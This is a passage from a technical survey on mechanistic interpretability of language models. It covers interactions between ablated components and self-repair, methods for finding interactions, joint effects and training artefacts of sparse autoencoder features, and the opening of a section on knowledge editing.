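| Effect of restoring either one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient averaged between the two runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ablating either part of the OR gate alone has no effect, so both parts score zero, although ablating them together destroys the behaviour. In the AND gate, ablating either part has the full effect, so the two scores sum to 2, twice the effect of ablating both. Restoring one part at a time identifies the parts of the OR gate but not those of the AND gate, because restoring one part of an AND gate does nothing while the other is still corrupted.

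Gradients miss the same components as removal and restoration. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b for the OR gate and b for the AND gate. In the intact network, where b = 1, the derivatives are 0 and 1, the same as the effects of removing a. In the corrupted run, where b = 0, they are 1 and 0, the same as the effects of restoring a. Averaging gradients at points between the two runs, as EAP-IG does, finds both pairs but can't distinguish them from an additive gate.

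Running the removal and restoration tests on all n components takes only 2n + 2 runs. A component's removal effect minus its restoration effect is exactly its interaction with all the other components as a block. This difference doesn't identify which of them the component interacts with, and positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares joint and separate ablation of attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper interprets as redundancy. But if two components can compensate for each other, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. A smaller joint effect is expected when both components are needed, as in an AND gate, for example when the heads supply the neurons' input. The result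 also comes from a single measurement that was not replicated.

### Self-repair

The best-known case of backup comes from GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers do much of the work to copy the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

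McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared its direct effect (what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit) with its total effect (how much the logit changes after the layer is removed). When they removed a middle layer, later parts of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain this because the model was trained without it.

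Some of this compensation came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit and did so less after the ablation. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

The effects of removing components don't add even in this linear example. Removing only the later component raises the logit by 0.7x, so the separate changes sum to +0.4x, but removing both lowers it by 0.3x. The rule that effects add when the rest of the network is affine applies to units in the same layer, not to two components where one feeds the other.

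*Copy Suppression* (2023) identified two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress names the model is about to predict. These heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the removal of the name movers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the evidence to single heads and ordinary text. They found that self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of a helpful head, so removing the head improved the prediction.

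One of the mechanisms they identified isn't really a backup at all. The network divides its final activation by a scale S before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the activation shorter, so the new scale S′ is smaller and all the remaining contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the scale by about 2%, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. Rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the loss, even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this a rough figure. A few MLP neurons also accounted for much of the repair on any given token, but the neurons differed between prompts.

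Single ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a component's effect rarely changes which ones rank at the top. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified as important or unimportant.

### Does a backup switch on?

"Backup" suggests a component that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components are active all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (the natural value) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). They then measured how much each later unit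 contributed to the correct verdict, and found that it followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose a unit has own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. In the intact network, its contribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it looks irrelevant. When λ falls to 0, its contribution rises to 0.5, although the rule that determines it hasn't changed.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable IOI heads followed the law, and all seven worked against the removed signal. Some of the noise in earlier studies may arise because setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a different λ on each prompt.

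The evidence for a linear relationship is good within this range, but the four larger models were tested on only one task, and the units were chosen from a list of those that promote or suppress words related to truth. There were also still interactions in models where two neurons carried the signal, since slightly weakening both changed later units by more than the sum of the separate changes.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds that compensation involves much of the network. Removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.51 came from MLP layers and from heads that aren't known for copy suppression. Compensation also occurred when the weights of retrieval heads in another model were rounded to 4 bits, so it doesn't require removing heads completely.

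### Gates in a real circuit

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that produces a behaviour. Most automated methods find circuits by removal, so they should miss some OR connections. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore search once by removal and once by restoration. They classify connections found only by removal as AND, only by restoration as OR, and by both as additive.

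They checked these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by cutting one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, cutting one connection did about as much damage as cutting two. For OR gates, cutting one had little effect. For additive gates, cutting the second clearly increased the damage. OR gates almost always received connections from heads with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. Additive gates contributed the most to the output, which gives some support to scoring components separately.

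The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the removal search keeps many more connections than the restoration search, some additive connections will be mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits about the same number of connections. Their combined circuits varied less between random seeds, probably because an ordinary search keeps an arbitrary member of each OR gate. But the combined circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour any better than ordinary circuits, since an OR gate needs only one working member to do so.

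*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures all 45 pairs among ten heads on the same task. The most redundant pair was a duplicate-token head and an induction head, both of which respond to repeated text. The strongest cooperation was between induction heads and heads that suppress the repeated name. Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but substantial effects when ablated in pairs.

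### Searching without testing every subset

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 attention heads. Testing only single components and pairs is more realistic. With one run of the intact model included, this takes 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 runs, which is 4,657 for 96 heads and about 525,000 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B. In one study, testing an ablated version of this model on 120 questions took 1.7 seconds. At that speed, the larger search would take about ten days. A model with 229,376 MLP neurons has 26 billion pairs, which is too many to test in full.

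Pairwise ablation also misses larger groups. If any one of three components is enough to produce a behavior, removing two of them has no effect, so every pair seems unimportant.

Researchers who already know the main components can remove them first, then test each remaining component in the damaged network. Gong and colleagues use a method called CoAx, which scores a component by how much its ablation effect grows once the known set is removed. For an OR gate with inputs a and b both on, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1 once a is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that this change in effect includes the component's interactions of every order with the removed set, yet CoAx needs only about 2n runs for n components.

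CoAx identified the eight IOI backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. CoAx's AUROC fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other heads that did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not only on the amount of damage. A simpler measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the correct name, scored slightly higher at 0.971, but it requires knowing the competing answers.

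Second derivatives avoid separate ablations. For small changes, the interaction of a and b is approximately

(change in a) × (change in b) × ∂²g/∂a∂b.

The derivative is −1 for the OR gate and +1 for the AND gate, so in these examples it gives the exact answer. The full table of second derivatives, the Hessian, has n² entries. It also describes the function only near a single input. For example, ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND gate when the inputs are 0 or 1, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend. Integrated Hessians are meant to reduce such problems by combining second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input.

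The Shapley interaction index, from game theory, averages a pair's interaction over all the backgrounds that the other components can form, giving equal weight to each background size. When any one of three components is enough, two of them have an interaction of 0 if the third is present and −1 if it is absent, so the index is −0.5 and detects the group that pairwise ablation missed. Calculating the index exactly requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of the n components.

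### Sparse recovery

Sparse recovery methods assume that only a few interactions matter. They write the output when a set S of components remains as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T and F(T) is the coefficient of subset T. The OR gate has coefficients of ¾ for the empty set, −¼ for each component and −¼ for the pair. The AND gate has ¼, −¼, −¼ and +¼. The empty set's coefficient is just the average output over all subsets. The coefficients for single components are the same in both gates, while the pair's coefficient has the opposite sign. The single-component coefficients aren't zero, however, so even an additive model fitted to random subsets would notice both parts of the OR gate, unlike single ablation.

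*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding the large coefficients without listing them all. It removes components in carefully chosen patterns that mix the coefficients into groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, its sign changes across the patterns encode the subset of components it belongs to, and an error-correcting code recovers that subset. Kang, Butler and colleagues tested SPEX on input words, where it scaled to about 1,000 words, but the mathematics also applies to network components.

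SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten. It tests random subsets of the inputs, fits an ensemble of small decision trees to the results and calculates the coefficients from the trees. This works well because when a group of inputs interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually have large coefficients too. The trees can miss interactions that don't follow this pattern.

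| Method | Runs for n components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | n + 1 | 97 for 96 heads |
| Removal and restoration | 2n + 2 | 194 for 96 heads |
| CoAx, with a known main set | about 2n | about 190 for 96 candidates |
| All pairs | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 4,657 for 96 heads |
| Exact Shapley interactions | 2ⁿ | 8 × 10²⁸ for 96 heads |
| SPEX | grows with log n at fixed settings | about 20,000 for 100 inputs |
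| ProxySPEX | chosen by the user | 5,000 for 96 heads |

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to groups of three layers in Llama-3.1 8B, with 96 heads per group. They measured accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about 2.5 hours, then fitted a model to the results and used it to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned networks were more accurate than networks chosen by an additive model or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions mattered more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

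Testing every pair would have taken about as much compute, but random subsets also provide information about larger groups. However, each subset removes about half of the heads, so the interactions are those of a heavily damaged network and may differ from those in the intact one.

### A test with known answers

Methods for measuring interactions are hard to check on a language model because nobody knows the true interactions. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to recognise artificial languages with 100% accuracy. One language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, so a good method should find a strong interaction between each opening bracket and its partner. These are interactions between inputs, but the same formulas apply to components.

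The table shows how highly each method ranked the correct partner, where 1 means always first and about 0.5 is chance. The columns differ by what replaced the removed brackets.

| Method | Zero | Other bracket type | Values from valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing both brackets | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

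The plain Hessian, which needs no replacement value, scored 0.41, compared with 0.93 on a simpler language where only the first two symbols mattered.

The choice of replacement made more difference than the choice between joint removal and the Shapley index, which takes much more computation. But the best replacement was different for ordinary English. In a RoBERTa language model that judged whether sentences were grammatical, zero was among the best replacements, with scores of 0.70 to 0.75 for joint removal and the Shapley indices. These scores are weaker evidence because they were measured against a grammatical parse, which the model may not follow.

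### Consistent or specific circuits

Removing a group of units together shows that the group matters, but not that it is specific to one task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units by EAP-IG score. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

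| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance nearly as much as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. SAE features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neurons.

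Redundancy may partly explain the low consistency of neurons, since different examples may rely on different members of an OR-like group. The study didn't test this, and it scored units one at a time. The circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. A second gradient-based method confirmed the contrast between components and neurons, but its component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task (1 means identical), less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

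## Predicting the joint effect of sparse autoencoder features

SAE features can interact, just as heads and neurons do. Their contributions add up in the activation because the decoder is linear. Their effects on the output may not add up, because the later layers are nonlinear.

For example, suppose two features contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (h₁, h₂), and a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The neuron's value is 3 with both features, 1 with only one and 0 with neither. Removing either feature alone lowers it by 2, so adding the separate effects predicts a drop of 4, but removing both lowers it by only 3.

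### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala's experiments measure how much these interactions matter in real models. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose the 16 features with the largest activations at one layer and token position.
2. Keep a random subset S of them and subtract the contributions of the others. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the original activation.
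3. Run the rest of the model and record an output g(S), such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Fit a model of g to 256 of them and test it on the other 128.

The additive model has a constant and one number for each feature, or 17 coefficients. The pairwise model adds a number for each of the 120 pairs. The additivity residual of order r is the share of the variance in g that the best model of that order leaves unexplained:

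SARᵣ = average of (g(S) − best order-r prediction)² / V,

where V is the variance of g(S) over the random subsets. An SAR₁ of 0.05 means that the best additive model explains 95% of the variance.

When every subset is equally likely, the residual has an exact link to the interaction formula from the first section:

SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ (average interaction of i and j)² / 16V.

The sum covers all pairs, and each average covers all the backgrounds the other features can form. Similar terms for larger groups of features make up SAR₂.

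The 16 is easy to explain with two features. If their interaction is I, the best additive model is off by I/4 on each of the four subsets, so its average squared error is I²/16. The residual is then I²/16V:

| Response | Output with neither, first, second, both | Interaction | Variance | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, ½, ½, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 3/16 | 1/3 |
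| Exclusive or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 1/4 | 1 |

AND and OR have the same residual because squaring removes the sign, so the residual can't distinguish cooperation from redundancy.

A large residual also doesn't always lead to bad choices. For AND, the best additive predictions are −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾, which correctly put "both" first. For exclusive or, the best additive model predicts ½ for every subset, so it can't help choose between them. Ma and colleagues prove that the best additive model's ranking error is never larger than SAR₁. This error counts the pairs of subsets that the model puts in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs with large differences in output.

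### Removing active features

The main experiments cover six behaviours in three models, at a layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each. The table shows the median SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts, estimated on subsets not used to fit the additive model.

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
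| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

The additive model therefore explains at least 92% of the variance in a typical prompt. It also ranks subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between its predictions and the actual outputs, compared with 0.996 for the pairwise model. Including pairs improved the ranking in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, although the additive model left little room for improvement.

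Including pairs helps more when the goal is to find the single best subset. When we use the additive model to choose among the test subsets, the output falls short of the best one by 2.7% of the full range on average, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random groups of three gave worse rankings in every combination, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more coefficients.

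The pairwise model needs more data, as joint methods usually do. With 160 subsets to fit its 137 coefficients, it ranked subsets better than the additive model in only 9 of the 18 combinations. With 192 subsets it did better in 17, and with 224 in all 18.

In early layers (8 or 9), the residuals ranged from 0.11 to 0.28 for copying, factual recall and indirect object identification. They fell by the last layer tested in eight of nine comparisons, probably in part because fewer nonlinear layers remained. In the ninth, copying in Llama, the residual rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

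Smaller changes should interact less. When we shrink the removals, the separate effects shrink in proportion, but the interaction between a pair shrinks with the square of the removal size. The interaction's share of the variance also falls with the square, so halving every removal should cut the residual to roughly a quarter if the changes are small enough. In the experiments, halving the removals lowered the residual in eight of nine settings.

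### Are SAE features better than other coordinates?

Low residuals could mean that the rest of the network is nearly affine over this range, in which case any coordinates would give low residuals. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same subspace and have the same sum, so removing all of them has the same effect as removing all the features, and only the steps in between differ.

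SAE features had a lower median residual than these rotated coordinates in all 18 combinations. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral (0.022 versus 0.120) but tiny for number comparison in the same model (0.065 versus 0.066).

This is fairly good evidence that the choice of coordinates matters. This kind of check is also useful because, as Shi and colleagues point out, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

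Part of the advantage may come from the sizes of the features, though. If one feature accounts for nearly the whole effect, the output depends almost entirely on whether that feature is on or off, and an additive model can fit any function of one on-off variable exactly. A rotation spreads that feature over many mixtures, which gives them more opportunities to interact. Random rotations are also a weak baseline. In MIB, SAE features did no better than plain dimensions.

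SAEs with better reconstruction don't seem to have features that combine more predictably. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours. They measured how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing features would raise or lower the output. This error rate had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.43 with SAR₁, but only −0.11 to −0.01 with the SAE's reconstruction error.

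### Adding features to steer a model

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing active ones. They used 16 features that an earlier study had selected because their activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Each feature belongs to a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, from layer 12 to layer 30. They tried 1,024 combinations of these features at fixed strengths, measured accuracy on 1,400 questions, and used half of the combinations to fit the models.

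| Measure | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Weighted ordering error | 0.14 | 0.06 |

One possible reason for the difference is that steering adds a feature whether or not it fits the context, whereas removing an active feature takes away something the model produced for that prompt. Steering can therefore move the activation outside its usual range, where a linear approximation is less reliable. Another possible reason is that the 16 additions enter at different layers, so the later ones pass through nonlinear layers whose inputs the earlier ones have already changed.

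The choice of output probably matters too, since the removal experiments measured logits and this one measured accuracy. Effects that add in logits can interact on another scale, as the first section showed, and accuracy is an extreme case. If the correct option is 1 logit behind the leading one and steering each of two features closes the gap by 0.6, the answer changes only when both are steered. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so the residual of 0.64 isn't directly comparable with the values of 0.015 to 0.082 for removal. Measuring the correct option's logit in the steering test would show how much of the difference comes from using accuracy.

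The pairwise model improved the ranking in 10 of 14 subjects. In chemistry, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71, but in law it fell from 0.51 to 0.42. With only 100 questions per subject, a model with 137 coefficients may fit accidental patterns. In a smaller version of the test, the additive residual was 0.26 with six features and 0.78 with 16, so interactions may be a minor problem for someone who adds only a few.

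### Three features with a joint effect

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering with that feature alone at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead recommend testing a grid of single features, groups of features and random directions, each at several strengths.

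The main example uses three features in Qwen3-1.7B, labeled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers ("I don't have personal thoughts") and wonder. Their directions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Subtracting 500 units along any one of them did not disrupt answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe. Subtracting 500 units along all three sometimes produced a recipe with the right layout but meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

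Three nearly orthogonal pushes of 500 combine into one of about 955, so the larger total could explain the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also tested other pushes of similar length and counted the outputs with such codes:

| Intervention | Length of the push | Outputs with meaningless codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 955 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
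| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other groups of three features | about 955 | 0 of 360 |

The joint rate of 9.7% is clearly higher than the rate for random directions. The comparison with the philosophy feature is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The sample is also small, with 12 outputs for each of six prompts, and four of the seven cases are soup recipes.

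The other groups of three features caused repetitive or otherwise broken text in 8% to 54% of outputs, compared with 4% for the main group. The measure in the table detects particular codes that appeared in the main group's outputs, so it is biased towards finding an effect in that group. The evidence therefore suggests that the main group causes a distinctive kind of damage, but not that it causes more damage overall.

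Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing with concrete content, which seems too strong. They selected features that were more active on introspective questions than on tasks such as recipes. Subtracting a fixed 500 from a barely active feature pushes its activation far in the opposite direction rather than removing something the model was using.

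Tests in two other models support part of the result. In Gemma-2 2B, adding three features broke 58% of answers to unrelated requests, compared with 0% for one feature at the same strength and 1.7% for random directions that matched the length of the joint push. In Llama-3.1 8B, subtracting three features broke 21% of answers, compared with 0% for one feature at the same strength. But one feature scaled to the length of the joint push broke 12.5%, and the confidence intervals for these two results overlapped heavily, so most of the joint effect could come from the size of the push.

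Even a single feature's effect may not be proportional to its strength. One Gemma feature was labeled as relating to AI disclaimers, and subtracting 200 along its direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%. It also raised the share of answers written in the first person plural ("we") from 6% to 100%, although the text remained coherent. This second effect could not be predicted from the label, which was based on the texts that activate the feature.

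Ablating one feature can also fail to reveal its role because the same information is available elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's personas, finds that the model often reads the same information at several tokens, each with its own features. After an ablation at one token, the model can recover the behaviour from another.

### Features that cancel each other

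Ablating a single feature can exaggerate its importance as well as hide it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identify massive activations as one cause. These are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens, and they put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of the ten language models studied.

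An SAE can reconstruct this principal component with one feature that points along it, or with several features whose perpendicular parts cancel. For example, suppose the principal component lies along the first coordinate axis and the activation is (10, 0). Two features with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 10, contribute (5, 8.7) and (5, −8.7), which sum to (10, 0).

| Features removed | What remains | Squared error along the component | Squared error elsewhere |
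|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | (5, 8.7) or (5, −8.7) | 25 | 75 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 100 | 0 |

When the sideways parts of two features cancel each other, removing one feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. Removing the second feature as well undoes that part of the damage.

Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. They took the 50 features whose removal did the most harm and measured the increase in the model's loss, in nats per token. They then repeated the test, removing only the part of each feature's contribution along the principal component or only the rest.

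| Part removed | Sum of 50 separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contributions | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along the component | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the rest | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The near-perfect additivity in the first row is a coincidence. In the separate ablations, nearly all the damage appears to come from outside the component, but the joint ablation shows that the component itself matters more. Comparing only the total effects would not have revealed this difference.

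These features also depend on the random seed, since many different groups of features can reconstruct the same principal component. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An investigator who ranks features by single ablation could therefore study mostly features that another training run would not reproduce. The two Gemma models in the study had weaker principal components and did not show this problem.

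Penalizing feature strengths discourages the cancelling solution. In the example, the two features have a total strength of 20, while one feature along the component needs only 10. With such a penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred across seeds rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the principal component is at least 0.01. In the models tested, this removed at most 4% of the active dictionary, and 78% to 96% of the new top 50 features recurred across seeds. Removing the component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards worked about as well, and it also reduced the reconstruction error outside the component.

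### How training creates dependence

The features in an SAE also depend on each other because they are trained together to reconstruct activations with as few active features as possible. If a small SAE has one feature for mathematics, a larger one may have separate features for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures feature splitting by checking whether a classifier for some property, such as words beginning with L, improves sharply when it can use two SAE features instead of one.

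Splitting affects steering because no single feature covers the whole concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better results from adding a feature together with others that have similar representations than from choosing features by statistical scores alone.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains, but it fails to activate on some examples it should cover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short".

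The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "the word short" along orthogonal unit directions p and c, so the activation for "short" is p + c. An SAE with one feature for each direction uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the second feature instead points along (p + c)/√2, that feature alone can represent the word at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

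Ablating the "starts with S" feature on "short" then has no effect, because the feature is already off. Ablating the "short" feature removes information about both the word and its first letter. Testing one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the first letter here. *A is for Absorption* finds that absorption becomes more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

Narrower SAEs have the opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has too few features, it mixes correlated concepts into the same one. In one of their experiments, concept 1 is present in 25% of examples. Concept 2 appears in a fifth of those and never alone, and the SAE has only one feature. We can estimate the best direction from the average products of the two concepts, which form the matrix

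(0.25, 0.05; 0.05, 0.05).

Its top eigenvector points along (1, 0.24), so the best single feature includes about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1. The trained SAE learned almost exactly this ratio. When the concepts were negatively correlated, its feature included a negative amount of concept 2, and when they were independent, the feature contained only concept 1.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 features to SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B and continuing training. If a new feature learns a concept that an old feature partly contains, the old feature's direction should change to remove that part. In Gemma, this effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer features but still present with 65,536.

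Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption but hedge more. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to penalties computed on each example separately, and reports that penalizing inconsistency across examples reduces both without hurting reconstruction.

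### Putting interactions into the decoder

An SAE can also learn one feature for a combination of concepts, such as "red triangle", instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that this can give the same reconstruction with fewer active features. But the dictionary then no longer shows how the parts combine.

PolySAE tries to avoid this by including interactions in the decoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder, which produces the feature strengths z, but reconstruct the activation as

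x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

The first two terms are an ordinary SAE decoder. The vector z ⊗ z lists all products zᵢzⱼ, so B gives each pair of features its own direction, and Γ does the same for groups of three. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

The motivating example is "Starbucks". Suppose a "star" feature points along (1, 0, 0), a "coffee" feature points along (0, 1, 0), and the activation for "Starbucks" is (1, 1, 1), where the third coordinate represents the brand. With both features at strength 1, a linear decoder gives (1, 1, 0), so it needs a separate Starbucks feature to represent the brand. PolySAE can instead add (0, 0, 1) times the product of the two strengths, which is zero if either feature is absent.

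With 16,384 features, z ⊗ z has about 268 million entries, too many for a separate direction each. PolySAE therefore first compresses z to a small number of weighted sums, typically 64, and squares each one. Squaring creates the products, since

(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² = u₁²z₁² + 2u₁u₂z₁z₂ + u₂²z₂².

A final matrix turns the squares into directions in activation space. In GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% more parameters.

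Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four models with up to 2 billion parameters and three types of SAE. They measured how well the single best feature could classify texts by topic, language or sentiment. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 points. The gain was about 12 points for GPT-2 but only 3 for Gemma-2 2B, the largest model, so the improvement may not carry over to larger models.

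Reconstruction error barely changed, and it was lower than the ordinary SAE's in only three of the 12 comparisons. This is somewhat surprising, because if products of features explain much of the activation, a decoder that can use them should reconstruct it better. The interaction terms may mainly change what the individual features represent.

The strength of the learned interactions has a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features are active together, so the interactions don't just reflect co-occurrence. Some interactions are also easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 pairs on whether their interaction matched the features' combined meaning, and about 12% scored above 0.9.

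In a steering test on GPT-2, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two features and measured how highly the model ranked a word for their combination. PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. With "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model produced the name of the Keystone XL pipeline. They added only the linear directions, Aᵢ and Aⱼ, without the interaction term, so the test supports PolySAE's individual features more than its account of how they interact.

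The interaction term also can't fully distinguish a compound from features that happen to be active together. If "star" and "coffee" are active at the same token for a reason unrelated to the brand, PolySAE still adds the same brand direction, unless the strengths of the two features or the other active features differ.

PolySAE involves a trade-off for predicting joint effects. Removing "coffee" from its reconstruction also removes the product of "coffee" and "star", so the effects of features no longer add, even in the activation. The later layers are still nonlinear, and Koromilas and colleagues did not test whether the model's output becomes easier to predict.

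## Editing stored facts without disturbing others

Steering and ablation affect a model only while someone applies them. Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, for example to update the name of a company's chief executive. The new weights affect how the model processes every later input, so an edit should change one fact without disturbing the many others that depend on the same weights. How well this works depends on how much the activations for different facts overlap.

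### An MLP layer as a memory

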